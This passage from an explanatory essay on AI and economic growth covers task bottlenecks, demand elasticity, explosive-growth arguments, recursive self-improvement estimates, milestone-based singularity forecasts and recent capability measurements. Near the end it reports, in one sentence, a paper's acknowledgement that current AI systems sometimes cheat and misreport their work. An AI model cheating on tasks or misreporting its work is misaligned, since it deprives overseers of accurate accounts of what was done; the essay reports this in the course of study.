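Output can never exceed twice the level of task b, however much of task a the machines complete. The limit is much tighter if the automated task was a small part of the economy. With the same kind of formula and many tasks, unlimited amounts of something that made up 2 per cent of output would raise the total by only about 2 per cent.

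This result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the harmonic mean it is 0.5. If it were 0.8, unlimited amounts of task a would raise output 16-fold. At 1 or above, output would have no limit.

Aghion, Jones and Jones build this idea into a model of the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They connect it to the *cost disease* that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, so growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

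In one growth model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth is nonetheless steady, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because their few remaining tasks are essential and become expensive compared with everything that machines make. Unlike Clark's horses, people in this model always have some tasks that machines can't do. Such tasks can also prevent runaway growth when machines automate research.

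Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure these "weak links". They calculate that 87 per cent of the growth in American private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Even with better machines, the unautomated tasks would have held output back. When they project the historical pattern forwards, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In an extreme version, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

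Those projections are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated, a measurement they call "heroic". Their model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but firms sometimes get rid of a scarce task by reorganising the work, as factory owners did when electric motors let them abandon line shafts.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at great speed while a person still has to choose which matrix to invert. Faster growth therefore requires machines to take over the vast majority of such weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones still expects AI itself to keep improving very quickly.

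Critics mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but expect them to disappear sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the large gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts mainly to this disagreement. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects automation to come earlier than they assume, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent.

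### Demand for computing

The economist John Quiggin reaches a similar conclusion in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) by considering what people would buy if computing kept getting cheaper. The result depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which compares how much more people buy with how far the price falls. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend more on computing in total as it gets cheaper, and computing's share of the economy grows. If it is below 1, they spend less and that share shrinks.

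The table shows what happens if computing starts at 4 per cent of all spending and its price falls a thousandfold, as it would in 20 years if it halved every two years.

| Elasticity of demand | Spending on computing relative to everything else | Computing's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls to about 1/32 | 0.1% |
| 1 | Unchanged | 4% |
| 1.5 | Rises about 32-fold | 57% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, computing becomes almost free and contributes less and less to growth, so the economy's growth slows to the rate of everything else. If it is 1.5, the economy's growth rate moves towards that of computing, as in the example that explained Hanson's growth modes. Growth can continue at around 3 per cent only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Economists call this a *knife-edge*, because a small change in the elasticity leads to a very different result. In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity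 was a little above 1. He suggested that it might stay near 1 if most problems resembled weather forecasting, where each further improvement of the same size takes many times more computing.

Quiggin (2026) returned to the argument in November 2026 and applied it to AI. He thought AI could grow until it takes over the economy if highly intelligent AI agents arrive. Otherwise, it could transform coding and mathematics but leave most other work largely unaffected, and companies would lose most of what they had invested in data centres. He considered the second outcome slightly more plausible but said nobody could be certain.

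But the elasticity could change. When computers learn to do a new kind of work, people have a new reason to buy computing. If computers could do almost any job, demand for them would probably rise very quickly as they became cheaper. The answer to Quiggin's question therefore depends, like the argument about weak links, on how many tasks machines can learn to do.

In 2015 William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American data. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012, so if a singularity were close, productivity growth should have been speeding up, capital's share of income rising, and consumers' spending moving towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen, but most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. The data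 are from before generative AI, so the tests are worth repeating, but seven decades of extremely fast progress in computing had not been enough to speed up the economy.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson set out the case for runaway growth in detail in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output growing more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate, and asked whether it could happen by 2100.

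He mainly argues that AI could restart Kremer's loop. If AI systems could replace researchers and other workers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. He adds that many standard growth models, including ones that economists designed to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth if machines can replace people very effectively.

One objection is that the world economy has never grown at anything like 30 per cent a year. Davidson points out that the growth rate has risen tenfold before, from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent over thousands of years, and then from 0.3 to 3 per cent over a few hundred. This is a good reply to the claim that a large jump is impossible, but a weak basis for predicting when one will happen, because the early figures, as Garfinkel argued, are unreliable.

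Economists in the survey that Davidson cites gave explosive growth little chance. Every one of them thought it at least 90 per cent likely that average growth in income per person would stay below 5 per cent until 2100. Davidson notes that the survey showed them growth rates only from the 20th century and did not ask about AI. They also rated their own expertise in the subject at just 6 out of 10.

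Output can't become infinite, but the model only has to hold for a limited period. Growth of 30 per cent a year for a decade would multiply output by only about 14. Another objection is that research has diminishing returns, but Davidson's preferred models already assume that ideas get harder to find. The question is whether the number of AI researchers would grow fast enough to compensate.

Bottlenecks are a harder problem for Davidson's case. He found the objection only partly convincing, but his argument doesn't deny it. He assumes AI that can replace people very effectively, whereas Jones and Tonetti ask how long it would take to automate the last tasks. Someone could accept both arguments and still expect explosive growth to arrive very late or never. No industry has yet shown explosive growth, which is evidence that it isn't close but weaker evidence against its happening by 2100.

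Like Roodman, Davidson thinks steady growth is hard to explain, because most models that explain technology produce it only when a parameter takes an exact value, such as φ = 1. He finds it more likely that a growing number of researchers has kept growth steady, in which case growth would fade as population growth slows. He concludes that explosive growth and stagnation by 2100 are both plausible alternatives to the steady growth that many forecasters assume.

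### How strong is the loop in AI research now?

Several researchers have recently tried to measure the loop directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability reaches infinity at a finite date, from *self-sustaining acceleration*. In the second, progress speeds up even though the number of people and chips stays the same. They multiply three numbers and check whether the result is above 1:

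1. the return to research
2. how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient.

For the return to research, they use 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third number, they use 6.5. This is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests and rises by about 4.5 points when software efficiency doubles. For output to run away, the second number must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research for each point. At that value, doubling efficiency doubles the research effort, which doubles efficiency again.

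Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current value at 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's best widely available model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when any benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. They also think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. A twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4 per cent.

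Other assumptions could reverse the conclusion. For example, the estimate is an average, and if the whole gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how quickly software efficiency is improving, which researchers dispute. The table assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
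|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of all three sizes, and with the highest one, their 9 per cent would pass the test. But research effort may recently have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI was 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier. Faster growth in effort would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation helps show what AI companies should measure, but it is not good evidence that the loop is safely below the threshold.

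A loop that passes the test can later stop amplifying itself. Suppose training an AI system involves two necessary processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. Their costs add up, so the process that AI can't improve eventually sets the limit, as task b did in the harmonic mean. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes a period of self-amplification that ends as research becomes harder. In its model, self-amplification can start before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast without self-amplification. Companies that learn from one another can be self-amplifying as a group even when none of them is on its own.

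AI research needs computing as well as software, because experiments run on chips and new algorithms may work well only with larger amounts of computing. Running more chips takes power, money and permission to build data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Higher AI revenue could pay for more chips and strengthen the feedback loop, but that takes longer than improving software.

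Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in a narrow set of skills is more likely in the near future than a general one. AI could improve rapidly at work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. The slower tasks would then limit the growth of total output, and some work would remain that only people could do.

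## How forecasts of a coming singularity have fared

Growth models can set out the conditions for runaway growth, but they rarely give a date. People who give dates have mostly extrapolated a historical pattern or judged how fast machines are improving. Some of those dates have passed. In 1965, for example, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but no one built one by the century's end.

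### Kurzweil's countdown

The best-known chart of accelerating history is "Countdown to Singularity" in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). For milestones such as the first stone tools and the industrial revolution, it plots how long ago each one happened on the horizontal axis and how long people (or evolution) took to reach the next one on the vertical axis. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

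Kurzweil took the points for one version of his chart from Theodore Modis, who had concluded from the same list that change was about to slow down. The list's 27 entries run from the first stars, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to 1995.

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev worked out what curve the points follow. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, divided 1 by each gap to get the number of milestones per year, and found that this formula fits almost perfectly:

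milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around AD 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago. The formula is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, although he printed a drawing of a hyperbola five pages after his chart.

Korotayev then did the same with the physicist Alexander Panov's list of "biospheric revolutions", which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

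| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 27 | 20 |
| End date of the best-fitting curve | 2029 | 2027 |
| Constant | 2.05 | 1.89 |
| Exponent (1 = simple hyperbola) | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Share of variation the curve accounts for | 99.89% | 99.91% |

Both end dates are close to 2026.87, the date von Foerster and his students calculated from population growth. Korotayev thinks all three curves describe one process.

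### Why a list of milestones would accelerate anyway

The main objection, which Sandberg and others have made, is that people remember the recent past in more detail. A historian might treat the printing press and the steam engine as separate milestones but lump a hundred thousand years of toolmaking into one.

A made-up list shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose somebody lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, regardless of their importance. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years. The rate at each event is 2 divided by the number of years since it happened. This is an exact hyperbola with a constant of 2, and it reaches infinity on the day the person makes the list.

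Modis's entries are spaced in roughly this way. On average, each is about 2.3 times as close to the year 2000 as the one before, which would give a constant of about 1.8. If each were three times as close, the constant would be 1.5. Most lists a person might plausibly write would therefore give a similar constant, so the agreement between 2.05 and 1.89 is not very surprising.

The near-perfect fit is also easy to get, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the end of the list. The two numbers therefore shrink together whatever the events are, and when they shrink by a factor of a billion, even a crude rule will account for most of the variation.

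The estimated end date depends almost entirely on the last four or five events in a list, and these are the ones whose importance is hardest to judge. For an event 1,440 years before 2000, such as the fall of Rome in Modis's list, moving the end date from 2000 to 2029 changes the predicted rate by only 2 per cent, and for earlier events the change is even smaller. Panov's own method put the singularity for his list in 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's fit to the same events.

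### What agreement between lists is worth

Kurzweil answered the charge of selective memory by plotting 15 lists of milestones by different people, all of which showed acceleration. Korotayev offers a stronger version of this defence. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's list, and they shared no sources. Panov read 27 of his 30 sources in Russian. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of milestones and their dates, until he saw how closely the two curves matched.

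But Modis's and Panov's lists agree on hardly any events. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, most of which don't match. Korotayev takes this mismatch as proof that the lists are independent. The mismatch also suggests that the curve does not depend much on what happened. Modis and Panov used different sources, but both looked back from about the year 2000.

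Lists of milestones that scholars drew up in 1700 or 1850 would make a better test. If the milestones on those lists also got closer together towards the scholars' own lifetimes, the pattern would come from their viewpoint. The objection doesn't apply to population and output, which have accelerated and can be measured without choosing milestones. But it does mean that milestone charts add little to that evidence of acceleration and can't reliably date a singularity.

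### A curve that bends

Korotayev does not expect a singularity in 2029 either. His formula implies about five new milestones between 2000 and late 2026, each comparable to the printing press or the industrial revolution, but even a generous count would find only two. He thinks technological change has begun to fall behind its hyperbolic curve, as world population growth did in the early 1970s, so the singularity date marks roughly when acceleration turns into slowdown.

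Others who work on such lists are divided. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a crucial turning point around the middle of this century and says that independent calculations agree on it. Korotayev replies that most of the researchers Nazaretyan cites never calculated a date, and that the one who did, Panov, got 2004.

The physicist David LePoire takes a view closer to overlapping transitions. His *Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* (2019) dates six transitions to about 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago, so each phase lasts about a third as long as the one before. Within each transition, though, discoveries follow an S-curve. The move to farming took about 9,000 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete. He regards the whole series as a large S-curve made of smaller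 ones. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* uses population as the precedent for expecting the series to slow.

The slowdown is plausible for population, where the data are good. For technology, Korotayev relies mainly on slower economic growth and other writers' estimates of when the pace of change peaked, which range from 1981 to about 2000. He first published his analysis in 2018, before AI systems could write software, so it can't show whether AI will reverse the slowdown.

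### Dates that people have named

| Who | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Ultraintelligent machine, probably by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Machines at human level in 2029, singularity in 2045 | Both still open |
| Musk (2026) | The singularity has begun | No stated test |

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Few people expected it before 2005, and it did not arrive by then. Machines now beat people at many tasks, but nobody has shown that they are more intelligent in general, so a large change would have to come in the next four years for his forecast to hold. If it does, he will have been roughly right more than thirty years ahead, which would be impressive even with a 25-year window.

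Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps 2029 as the date when machines match people and 2045 as the date of the singularity. Korotayev treats 2029 as Kurzweil's new date for the singularity, which makes the forecast appear to match the milestone curve. The 2029 date looked eccentric in 2005 but no longer does. Kurzweil reached it mainly from the falling price of computing and a guess at the brain's computing power, so if machines do match people in 2029, that would support this reasoning and not the chart of milestones.

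Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, wrote in January 2026, "We have entered the singularity." According to SmarterX, he was replying to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he had done more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Fair Observer reports that Musk also called 2026 the year of the singularity.

On the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis that month, he called AI and robotics a "supersonic tsunami" and said AI could already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms". He expected this to lead to a world without scarcity, in which people need not save for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, according to Fortune (2026). So he meant that a rapid wave of automation had started, not that forecasting had become impossible, since on the same podcast he used current trends to predict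 that China would far exceed everyone else in computing power for AI.

Other company heads have since used the word in a similar way. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman says "We are now, like, in the singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are in its "foothills". All three run or have run companies that sell AI, and a claim that the singularity has begun is hard to test unless the person making it says what should happen next. Musk's advice about retirement is the most testable of these statements.

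### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label allows for enormous effects. They claim that AI's effects will take decades because they depend on how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate technological change into several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations gradually change their work to suit them. The last steps are slow, as they were with electric motors in factories, and should be slower still in risky settings. An American company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

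They also warn against judging progress by tests. An AI system that passes the bar exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, which is a small part of what lawyers do. They cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption was already fast, since doctors and lawyers were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve or reorganise anything. This is a fair point about first use, but it is weaker against the argument about depth, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital changing how it works.

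The harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can use a better system in its own research almost at once, however slowly hospitals adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay the effects on the economy without delaying the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim. In a guide to the essay, published in September 2025, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of views they shared. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built "strong" general AI, roughly a system that can do almost everything people can do. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future, and that AI would soon get top scores on most existing tests. The two groups now differ mostly on when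 strong AI will come and how much difference it would make.

### What the latest measurements show

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A system's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second measure of progress.

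| Model | Date | METR's time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, so progress sped up. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, so it has not clearly shortened again. In March, METR also found a fault that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to a quarter.

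METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. Steady doubling and runaway growth would look the same on its chart until someone builds a test with more long tasks.

Epoch's index has no such ceiling yet. It rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and has since gained a fairly constant 14 or 15 points a year. This looks like a step change in the growth rate. A point on the index has no natural meaning, though, so steady gains in points could hide faster growth in something people care about more.

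Adoption is slower. In a US Census Bureau survey that repeated the same question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If adoption follows an ordinary S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users is doubling about every 22 months, and half of firms would be using AI a little over three years after the share reached 22 per cent. For electric drive in American factories, the same ratio took about five years to double. AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, but still over years. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as one that uses it for everything.

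Change is much quicker inside the AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI system, completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The company has nonetheless found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

These two findings are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 per cent faster. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work. It could get there sooner if it also helped people with their remaining tasks, but they would have to spend time checking its output.

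Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far about how AI spreads through the economy. They say less about what happens inside a company that both makes and uses AI, which is where a singularity would have to start.

### The warning of September 2026

Twenty-two researchers addressed that possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

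A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. They argue that those systems would then help to build better ones.

The paper's most quoted figure is that a year of progress at today's pace could take about five weeks. It rests on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated the return to research at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI did all the research and the return stayed that high, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Cunningham and colleagues used a return of 1, which would leave the pace unchanged. The five-week figure therefore depends on the return to research, which researchers can't yet measure well, and on nothing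 else slowing progress.

Chan and colleagues discuss several things that might:

- **Computing power.** If experiments need more of it in proportion to the size of the largest AI systems, better software alone can't cause an explosion. They consider the evidence mixed.
- **Data.** AI can learn quickly in mathematics and coding, where it can check its own answers, but biology depends on slower tests in the real world.
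- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** Sufficiently fast automation could overcome these in theory, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.
- **Time.** Training a large system can take three months or more.

The last point may matter more than the paper's short discussion suggests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time taken by each round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. A company that must train a new system for three months in every round can't meet that condition. It could still make very fast progress, or improve an existing system without retraining it from scratch.

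Chan and colleagues also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's figures give a similar date, late 2027, for AI to complete three-month projects half the time. Going from 16 hours to three months of full-time work, about 500 hours, takes five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. The forecast is a reasonable reading of the trend, but it extends the trend to tasks about thirty times as long as any that METR can reliably test.

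Chan and colleagues accept that today's systems sometimes cheat, misreport their work and need human help. They add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument. Olson (2026) notes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that Chan's group considers an explosion far from certain.

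The signatures carry some weight, since the people who run AI research can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they don't represent a consensus. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. According to Dong (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

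Like Cunningham and colleagues, Chan and colleagues think the feedback loop is still below the threshold but getting closer to it. They want governments to make AI companies report how fast their systems are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. With those figures, people outside the companies could estimate the return to research better than they can now.
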